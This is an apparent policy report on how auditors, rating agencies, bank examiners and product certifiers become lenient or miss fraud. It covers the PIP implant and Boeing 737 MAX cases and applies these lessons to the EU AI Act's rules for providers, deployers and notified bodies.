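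The study points to a risk in size thresholds, which legislators like because they spare small companies. If an authority exempted small AI developers from audits, the assessors of large developers would also lose clients. The typical grant auditor had only one such client a year, and AI assessors may be in a similar position. Hajda and colleagues suggest subsidising thorough audits when a threshold rises. Assigning auditors to companies would remove the competition for clients.

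### When the client bears more of the legal risk

If an auditor negligently misses an error, the client may sue the auditor for the resulting losses. The auditor often argues that the client was careless too. Under the audit interference rule, a court accepts that defence only if the client's carelessness interfered with the audit. Some US states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which shifted legal risk from auditors to their clients.

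In *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, Park and colleagues found that clients in those states then paid higher audit fees and were less likely to have to correct their published accounts later. Auditors now faced less legal risk, so fees should have fallen if they merely covered that risk. The researchers conclude that companies with more to lose bought better audits, and that the client's incentives can matter more than the auditor's.

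The study relies on changes in state law that no single company controlled. But courts do not change the law at random, and other things may have changed in those states in the same years. Fewer corrections can also mean that people found fewer of the errors. Even so, the result is relevant to Ball's proposal to protect certified AI developers from some lawsuits. A developer with less to lose from a faulty model has less reason to want a thorough audit, whatever penalties its assessor faces.

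### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

For much of the twentieth century, investors paid the agencies that rate bonds. In 1970, Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of bonds that were issued between 1971 and 1978 and rated by both.

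While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Because the study compares two ratings of the same bond, a general improvement in bond safety cannot explain the higher ratings. But S&P might have changed its methods in 1974 for reasons unrelated to fees. Issuers might also have told S&P more once they were its customers, and the higher ratings might then have been more accurate. The evidence against these explanations is that ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.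 However, these include riskier bonds, for which inside information is most useful. The study shows that ratings moved in the direction that paying customers wanted, but it is weaker evidence that the old ratings were right and the new ones wrong.

Going back to having investors pay for ratings would not remove the conflict of interest. An investor that already owns a bond wants a high rating, and one betting against the issuer wants a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) found that the client's position is likely to bias investor-paid ratings, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors in the rated company can counteract this. Similarly, if hospitals jointly paid for assessments of triage tools, those that had already bought a tool might prefer not to hear bad news about it.

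The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the present system by pointing out that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often, even among the mortgage-backed bonds at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked the bonds in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too highly, which is the error that issuers would pay for.

### Why the United States did not assign rating agencies

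After the crisis, a system for assigning rating agencies nearly became law. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. Under the amendment, a board overseen by the SEC would have chosen which agency gave the first rating to each new structured product (a security backed by a pool of loans or other assets).

The House of Representatives had passed no such provision. When negotiators merged the two bills into the Dodd-Frank Act, they replaced the board with a study, on which the SEC had to report within two years. The SEC was then to set up the Senate's system or a better one, but only as far as it judged this necessary or appropriate, and the Act set no deadline. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013, but the SEC did not adopt an assignment rule afterwards.

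Some of the objections were reasonable. An agency guaranteed a share of the work has less reason to improve its methods, a concern Bolton and colleagues raise about flat fees. Investors might also mistake an assigned rating for a government guarantee. And a board that wanted to reward accurate agencies would have to wait years to see which bonds defaulted. But delay stopped the reform without anyone having to win these arguments. Gujarat's audits, by contrast, were backed by a court order. A legislature that wants assigned AI assessors would be wise to write the assignment into the statute, with a date, instead of asking an agency to consider it.

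### Examiners inside the bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. In 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 of the largest, or about 36 per bank, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some teams work in OCC offices and others inside the bank. They meet managers throughout the year and carry out a series of examinations, each on a particular product, function or risk. If they find a significant problem, they can send the bank a confidential notice called a "matter requiring attention", and in severe cases the OCC takes public enforcement action. The AI developer Anthropic had given staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, employee-like access, and in October 2026 it compared them to examiners of this kind.

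A resident examiner sees things that a visitor would miss, such as a risk manager losing an argument. Unlike an auditor, the examiner also does not depend on the bank for future work. The OCC itself is less independent, because it is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank can leave by switching from a national charter to a state one. JPMorgan Chase's main bank has switched in both directions.

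Examiners who work closely with a bank risk being captured by it, because they rely on it for information, may come to share its outlook, and may hope to work there one day. The OCC therefore moves the head of each team to another bank every five years, but team leads have to change positions only every ten years and can stay at the same bank. The GAO has also urged the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to rotate the staff who manage its large-bank cases.

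The GAO found larger gaps in the OCC's records. Teams did not have to document the internal discussions or the conversations with a bank that led to important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. If an examiner's warning was dropped between the draft and the final letter, nobody could later find out why. The OCC agreed with one of the GAO's nine recommendations and rejected five. The GAO reviewed safeguards and did not measure how often examiners had given in to a bank.

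### Two examiners for the same bank

The best evidence on leniency comes from banks with state charters, which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting every 12 or 18 months. Each examination produces a rating of the bank's condition, which affects how strictly regulators treat it. The law fixes the rotation, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner in a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules.

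Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The difference was largest in the management quality score, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. According to Agarwal and colleagues, state examiners were more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy, especially unemployment, and partly because they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of a job in banking. An earlier version of the paper, from 2012, named capture by the industry as a partial cause.

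The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state examiners, objected to that early version in a letter (CSBS 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners constantly share information and often work together, so a rating rarely reflects only one side's judgment. If so, cooperation would pull their ratings together, and the true difference between the two may be larger than the measured one. A stronger objection is that the harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. A state examiner may know that a local bank can recover, and may fix a problem without a downgrade.

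Agarwal and colleagues report that more banks failed in states with more lenient examiners, and that a larger gap between a bank's two ratings made it more likely to fail later. The comparison between states is open to doubt, because high unemployment could both make examiners lenient and cause banks to fail. The fixed rotation provides much stronger evidence about which examiners were tougher than about the harm leniency caused.

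The leniency did not require bribes, job offers or fees that depended on the result. A national government's hopes for its AI companies could make its examiners lenient in the same way. Adding a milder overseer to a strict one did not help. Both kinds of examiner had overseen these banks in every period before the rotation began in the 1990s, and supervision became more lenient when the examiners started to alternate.

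In 2025 and 2026, federal regulators deliberately made bank supervision lighter, arguing that examiners had become preoccupied with procedure and should concentrate on serious financial risks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) says its examiners now give less priority to shortcomings in procedures and documentation. They may also no longer check for themselves whether a bank has fixed a problem if its internal auditors are good enough to rely on, which leaves the final check to the bank's own employees, according to a Reuters overview in the Miami Herald, *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026). American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that more large banks now count as well managed, but the Federal Reserve had changed the rating system, so the higher ratings are not evidence that the banks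 are better run.

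## Evidence from product certification and its failures

Private bodies have certified products for more than a century. The manufacturer usually pays them, and may be unable to sell a product that fails certification.

### From a technical standard to a recall

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical goods in Chicago in the 1890s with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which products might burn down the buildings they insured. Today, a company that wants UL's mark on an electric heater sends samples to UL, whose engineers test them against a technical standard. Manufacturers, safety experts and officials have agreed in that standard how hot the casing may get and what must happen if the heater tips over. If the samples pass, the company may put the mark on every heater it builds to the same design. UL inspectors then make unannounced visits to the factory to check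 that the heaters still match the samples.

The laboratories that test products also need to be checked. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, recognises laboratories as competent to test workplace equipment and audits them afterwards. Manufacturers can choose among several recognised laboratories, including UL. Once a heater is on sale, the Consumer Product Safety Commission collects reports of fires and injuries and can seek a recall.

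Federal law doesn't require a mark like UL's on most household products, but many retailers, insurers and local building codes do. This gives UL the kind of audience that DeAngelo's argument about reputation depends on.

The European Union writes more of the process into law, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. Legislation sets essential requirements for a type of product, and European standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. The law presumes that a product meeting the standards also meets the requirements. The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product to declare that it meets the requirements. It can do this without outside assessment if the product is low-risk, but for riskier products it must first hire a notified body, a certifier that a member state has judged competent and reported to the European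 Commission. Most notified bodies are private. National authorities monitor products already on sale and can order them off the market. The AI Act also uses notified bodies for some AI systems.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body to certify them, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

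TÜV had to inspect PIP's quality system (the company's procedures for controlling production), examine the file describing the implant's design, and keep checking that PIP followed its own procedures. The law allowed TÜV to make surprise visits and order tests, but did not generally require either.

Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. They kept the industrial gel out of PIP's books and falsified invoices so that it appeared to have bought enough medical gel. Employees removed the evidence before TÜV's annual inspections, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*.

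TÜV assessed the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved it every time. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that TÜV announced all eight visits, never physically inspected an implant and never audited PIP's business records. In 2009 the French regulator received information about possible problems, and investigators uncovered the fraud the next year. By then about 300,000 women had received the implants. About a quarter of the implants that surgeons later removed had ruptured.

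A French appeal court later said TÜV should have noticed that PIP bought too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made, as DW reported in *PIP breast implants* (2021). Comparing the two figures might have exposed PIP much earlier. The case is less clear than the court suggested, though, because the falsified invoices might have shown the right totals to an auditor who read only PIP's records. The supplier's own sales records would have been harder for PIP to falsify. Similarly, an assessor who wants to know whether an AI developer has trained an undisclosed model would do better to ask the company that rents computers to the developer than to rely on the developer's logs.

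TÜV's defence is that the regulations required it to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. It also points out that French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023).

### Whether the certifier had to pay

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so the women sued TÜV instead. Courts disagreed about whether it was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. The next year, a German appeal court ruled that TÜV had no duty to patients because certification served to help the manufacturer put its product on the market. In 2015, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV, and hundreds of women faced having to repay their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015).

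The German case, brought by a patient, went to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, not only to serve the manufacturer. But the court found that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. They must take all necessary steps only when they have evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. National law determines whether patients can claim damages if a notified body fails to do so.

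This rule gives a certifier a reason not to look for problems, because its duty to investigate begins only when evidence appears, and a certifier that never inspects an implant or an account book is unlikely to find any. Bac and Kucuksenel modelled a version of this problem that involves corruption, but a certifier that only wants to keep its costs down would behave in much the same way.

French courts were harder on TÜV. In 2018 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the ruling that had cleared it. In 2021 the Aix-en-Provence appeal court found TÜV liable and accepted claims from 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. A Paris court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

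Accounts of what happened next differ. TÜV stresses that in May 2023 the Court of Cassation quashed these rulings in whole or in part and sent the dispute to an appeal court in Lyon. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the same decisions had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. Both can be right, because the court could uphold the finding of fault while reopening other questions, and in the Paris case it quashed only part of the ruling. Two further French judgments in 2024 held that a certifier can be liable for failing to make surprise inspections, or inspections prompted by the circumstances, that it should have made and that could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

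The EU also changed its rules. Since 2021, its Medical Device Regulation has required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. This addresses the blind spot more directly than a lawsuit because it specifies in advance what the certifier must examine.

The Aix court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 13,456 women, or about €40 million in all. In 2023 the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 received that much, the total would be about €223 million. A sum that large would matter to a certifier, but a manager who approved PIP in 2001 had little reason to fear a judgment twenty years later.

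### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft makers to approve designs on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than the FAA's own engineers do, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. At Boeing, these employees worked in a special unit and applied the FAA's rules, but Boeing paid them and could promote or sideline them.

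The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at a time. The system could act repeatedly based on a single sensor.

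Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents that explained this change. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not. Boeing had also wanted to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because that could have led to more scrutiny and pilot training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed to treat MCAS as an addition to an existing system. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights whose pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

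*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US transportation department's inspector general, examined the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that limits in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as quoted in AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA had taken steps against undue pressure on staff in Boeing's certification unit, but the inspector general doubted that the agency could spot future dangers there. Boeing separately agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation.

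The FAA, arguably unlike TÜV, had the legal power to demand everything it needed, but it did not use that power because it did not know what to ask for. A late change to an AI system could easily go unnoticed in the same way unless developers have to report changes and somebody checks that they do.

### Handing certification back to Boeing

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act still lets the FAA delegate approvals to manufacturers' own engineers, and mainly makes it harder for companies to pressure them. The FAA must now approve each engineer who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these engineers face penalties. The FAA must also review new and critical design features itself before delegating their approval, and manufacturers must tell it about systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's input.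 An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit these engineers work in, which made interference harder, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate.

After the FAA approves an aircraft design, somebody must still inspect each new plane and certify that it is safe to fly. The FAA took this task away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the inspections in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume all of them because the two had been reaching similar findings. Funk (2026) reports this in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

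Having company and state inspectors work alternating weeks allows their findings to be compared at little expense, much like the rotation of bank examiners. But Boeing knew the FAA was making this comparison. Similar findings over ten months therefore show that Boeing's inspectors can be as strict as the government's when their authority depends on it, but not that they will stay as strict. The FAA could check this by taking back an occasional week at random.

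Government inspection had not been reliable either. In January 2024 a panel came off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The FAA had certified every new MAX itself since 2019, so its own inspectors had cleared that plane. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, now wants inspectors to focus on finding defects earlier in production. This seems sensible, since inspectors cannot easily see bolts behind a cabin wall during a final inspection.

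In October 2026, after years of delay, the FAA approved the MAX 10, a larger version of the Boeing 737 MAX. The approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

### What two scandals cannot tell a regulator

Both cases show how a certification system can fail, in enough detail to suggest fixes. A notified body can follow its procedures for a decade and miss a fraud, and a regulator can approve a system it has misunderstood. The cases do not show how often such failures happen.

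One exposed failure doesn't show how often certification fails. If newspapers expose one bad certificate out of the 10,000 a certifier has issued, there may be no others, or there may be 2,000 that nobody has noticed. Investigators also choose cases because they ended badly, which makes it hard to tell which practices predict failure. They found that TÜV announced its visits and never read the manufacturer's accounts, but if certifiers treated hundreds of honest manufacturers the same way, those practices are a poor predictor of fraud. The FAA had likewise used its system of delegation for decades, during which, the inspector general acknowledged, the agency had an excellent safety record.

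To measure how often certification fails, somebody has to check a sample of certificates whether or not anything has gone wrong, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Car inspection is one of the few fields where researchers have something close to such a failure rate. Studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Those estimates are for an older test of exhaust fumes that was easy to rig.

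### Car inspectors with rivals across the street

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used 28 million emissions tests from New York State between 2007 and 2010 to study whether competition makes inspectors more lenient. Private garages did most of these tests at a price fixed by the state, so they could attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and would take other repair work elsewhere.

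Each additional competing garage within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, about 7,000 of every 100,000 would normally fail, and one more competitor nearby would let 70 to 90 of those pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Cars in busy areas might simply be in better condition, or garages there might have better mechanics. Bennett and colleagues looked for places where the effect should vanish if competition was the cause:

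- Some stations inspect only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a city government or a university, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby.
- The test was easier to rig on cars from before 2001. The effect appeared in those cars and was close to zero in newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars rarely switch garages after a failure, and rivals made no clear difference to their pass rates.

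This pattern is hard to explain without cheating, although the researchers did not retest any cars. New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. This should concern any government that hopes to create a market of AI assessors quickly, because new assessors need clients most and have the least reputation to lose. The evidence from garages also supports the argument from Gujarat that a fixed fee does little to keep inspectors honest while customers still choose them.

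### Which factory auditors report more

Short and colleagues studied supplier audits that one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and underpaid workers. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain their findings. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

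| Difference between audits | Effect on violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| An auditor had been to the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | About 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more of the firm's courses | About one more violation |
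| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Who pays for an audit has a modest effect, about half a violation per audit. This is far smaller than the change in Gujarat, where the new rules covered much more than who paid. In the factory data, the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and the same firm did the audits either way. A public authority that changed only who pays might therefore see less improvement than it hoped for.

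Training is the cheapest factor in the table to change, yet most writing about assessors' incentives ignores it. Auditors who had taken courses in specific skills, such as spotting a manipulated payroll, reported more violations, but a postgraduate degree made no detectable difference. More experienced auditors also reported more violations, at least up to a point. The finding on returning auditors supports rotation. For complex AI systems, replacing one team member at a time would bring in a new perspective without losing what the team has learned.

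The result on surprise visits appears to conflict with the PIP case, but surprise may matter mainly for things that a company can hide overnight. PIP's staff could move the industrial gel before an inspection, whereas a factory can't build a missing emergency exit in a week. An AI developer can swap one version of a model for another in minutes, so its situation is closer to PIP's. However, nobody rechecked the factories in this study, so it is unclear whether teams that reported more violations were more thorough or merely fussier.

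### Vehicle inspection in New Zealand

New Zealand also lets private inspectors decide which cars are safe to drive, and its system now appears to work comparatively well. Owners choose and pay the garage, as in New York. The national transport agency, NZTA, authorises about 8,400 inspectors at 3,500 organisations, who check some five million vehicles a year.

The New Zealand Transport Agency (NZTA) improved its oversight of vehicle inspectors only after that oversight had failed. In 2018 a passenger died when his seat belt gave way in a crash, shortly after a garage had passed the car, and it emerged that NZTA had neglected to act on known problems with inspectors. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Regulating vehicle inspectors and inspecting organisations* describes the changes that followed what it calls "a significant regulatory failure". Would-be inspectors now go through a three-stage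 assessment and a character check. NZTA monitors inspectors after appointing them, and the Office found that it acts quickly when it has concerns. It can suspend inspectors or remove their authorisation, and by January 2025 it had prosecuted nine people for deliberate fraud.

The Auditor-General assessed how well NZTA vets and monitors inspectors, not how many unsafe cars still pass. Even so, New Zealand's experience suggests that letting assessors be paid by the clients they assess can be tolerable if the authority monitors the assessors and is willing to remove them. Removal is easier for NZTA because it can shut down one of 3,500 inspecting organisations with little effect on drivers, whereas shutting down a frontier AI assessor would be more disruptive.

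## How the EU AI Act divides duties among providers, deployers and assessors

The EU's AI Act extends the system of CE marks and notified bodies, which failed in the PIP case, to AI. It calls developers "providers". The Act became law in 2024, but many of its main duties have not started. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 and changed several rules on assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the combined text.

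The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside certification under older EU law. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act, such as hiring, education or credit scoring.

| AI system or model | Who assesses it | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
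| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider if it fully applies official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm | The provider, plus outside evaluators under a voluntary code | 2 August 2025 |

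A system on sale before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before that date and then avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

### Certifying the triage tool

Suppose the triage tool's maker wants to sell it to a hospital in the EU. The tool is high-risk on both grounds, because emergency triage is a listed use and software that guides diagnosis or treatment is a medical device. The maker therefore follows the procedure for medical devices, which generally involves a notified body for such software. The Omnibus sets no separate date for systems in both groups, so a cautious maker would prepare for December 2027.

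The maker must manage the tool's risks, check its training data, test its accuracy, build in logging and human oversight, and document all this. The notified body then examines the documentation and the maker's quality system, and keeps auditing that system after the sale.

The final text of the Omnibus requires the notified body to check both the AI and the company's quality system. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original Act let some products through without any check of the quality system. That check matters because a single inspection reveals little about how a company will deal with surprises from an AI system that keeps learning or behaves unpredictably. The European Commission's first draft of the Omnibus had the opposite flaw, since it would sometimes have allowed a check of the company without any test of the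 AI.

If the tool passes, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for compliance, and adds the CE mark. The certificate lasts up to five years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that a self-learning system makes within limits the maker described in advance do not count as substantial. The maker is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, so a late change could go into use without outside review, as Boeing's change to MCAS did.

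### When providers assess themselves

A company that sells a hiring tool must meet the same technical requirements, but it checks its own compliance without a notified body. The same is true of every other listed use except biometrics.

Whether a notified body must assess a biometric system depends on European technical standards, which EU law calls harmonised standards. A provider that follows them fully can assess its own system. If the standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body, unless the Commission has issued substitute specifications and the provider follows those. Publication of the standards will therefore reduce outside assessment of biometric systems. The standards are late, which is one of the European Union's stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body in a similar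 way. The Omnibus keeps this option for products containing AI, provided that the standards applied also cover the AI requirements.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed a requirement to include a short summary of the reasons in the register, so an authority that wants to know them now has to ask the provider.

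Another gap concerns custom-made medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most of these devices do not need assessment by a notified body, even in the higher risk classes. The AI Act's definition of high-risk products depends on that requirement, so AI in these devices can fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction.

### What the model company owes the tool maker

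A provider cannot document a foundation model that it knows little about. The Act therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

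This is a stronger check than the voluntary file the FDA has suggested, but the two companies still negotiate what the agreement contains. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue that small European companies have little bargaining power with large model developers, which often offer "take it or leave it" terms. Car manufacturers, by contrast, can usually insist that their suppliers get certified.

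If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, for example because the model company will not share it, the authority can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must provide any information it considers relevant within 30 days. Neither the company that makes the system nor its notified body can use this procedure, so it does not help with certifying new systems.

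### The hospital's duties

The hospital must use the tool as instructed, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell patients that a high-risk AI system is helping to make decisions about them. Employers that use hiring tools must give job applicants the same notice.

If the hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when used correctly, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the national authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. The provider generally has 15 days to file its own report, or 10 if someone has died. Because the hospital also reports to the authority, the provider cannot easily hide an incident.

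However, the hospital monitors the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. A provider that recommends little monitoring will hear of fewer failures. The hospital also has no duty to inform the notified body. The provider does, so the notified body may learn about its own mistakes only from the provider, which is its client.

Before first using most listed systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. They send the results to the authority, but the Act does not require anyone outside the organisation to verify them.

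### When the hospital becomes the provider

A deployer takes on all the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system. A contract can still assign the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies the system.
- It gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general chatbot to sort emergency patients.

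In the chatbot example, the hospital would need to certify the system as if the hospital had built it. The original developer must hand over technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing.

But the developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a company that never intended its chatbot for emergency rooms. However, developers could easily add the statement to every product's terms of use, which would leave the hospital with the provider's responsibilities but less of the information needed to meet them.

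### Rules for notified bodies

A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not design, market or advise on high-risk AI. It needs permanent access to staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data. It must be able to judge the work of any subcontractor and may use one only with the provider's consent, which could let a provider block an unwelcome specialist.

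A notified body must also carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. The Act does not set a minimum amount, although the PIP judgments show how large the damages can be. It also does not require notified bodies to rotate their staff, and it does not cap the share of their income that may come from one client.

The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, but the Act makes it harder to try several bodies until one grants a certificate. The provider must declare in its application that it has not applied to another body at the same time, and each body must tell the others about approvals it has refused or withdrawn. These rules do not cover informal inquiries to several bodies before the provider applies.

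Providers can normally choose their notified body. But if a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, the public authority that supervises such systems takes the notified body's place. This removes the commercial pressure on the assessor, but the authority would later have to investigate a system it had approved itself.

The other exception is new and comes close to what Gujarat adopted. The AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission chooses a notified body to act on its behalf, and the provider pays. This rule will rarely apply, because the AI Office does not supervise most AI in regulated products, and biometric systems are the only listed use that can require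 a notified body.

Each member state appoints a notifying authority to designate and monitor notified bodies. Other states and the Commission can object to a new designation. If a body proves incompetent and its state does nothing, the Commission can withdraw the designation. Properly issued certificates can then remain valid for nine months if the national authority sees no risk and another body takes responsibility for the systems. This grace period makes the threat of withdrawal more believable than under Ball's proposal, in which closing a certifier would immediately expose its careful clients to lawsuits.

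### Too few authorities to appoint the assessors

Many states have been slow to appoint notifying authorities, which designate notified bodies, so a count of notified bodies for AI would mean little yet. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans, found most states behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act, nine of the 27 states had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which polices systems on sale, by 17 June 2026. Twelve had made partial progress and six had appointed neither. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that medical device certifiers have complained about the delays.

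The Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies that already certify products assess the AI in them, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. A body that applies on the last day would have about six months to get the designation before the duties for AI in products begin.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the models behind such systems. All providers of general-purpose models must document them. Providers must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents if the models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluations of these models.

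The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a systemic-risk model in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full risk assessment, or is otherwise an accepted reference for safety.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

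Soder and Oueslati had asked for something similar while negotiators were still drafting the Code. They wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search failed, so that new assessors could count on future demand. But the developer runs the search and could discourage applicants by offering a low fee or imposing strict secrecy terms. The Code guards against this mainly by requiring a developer that used no outside evaluator to justify that to the AI Office. The developer also selects and pays the evaluators it does appoint.

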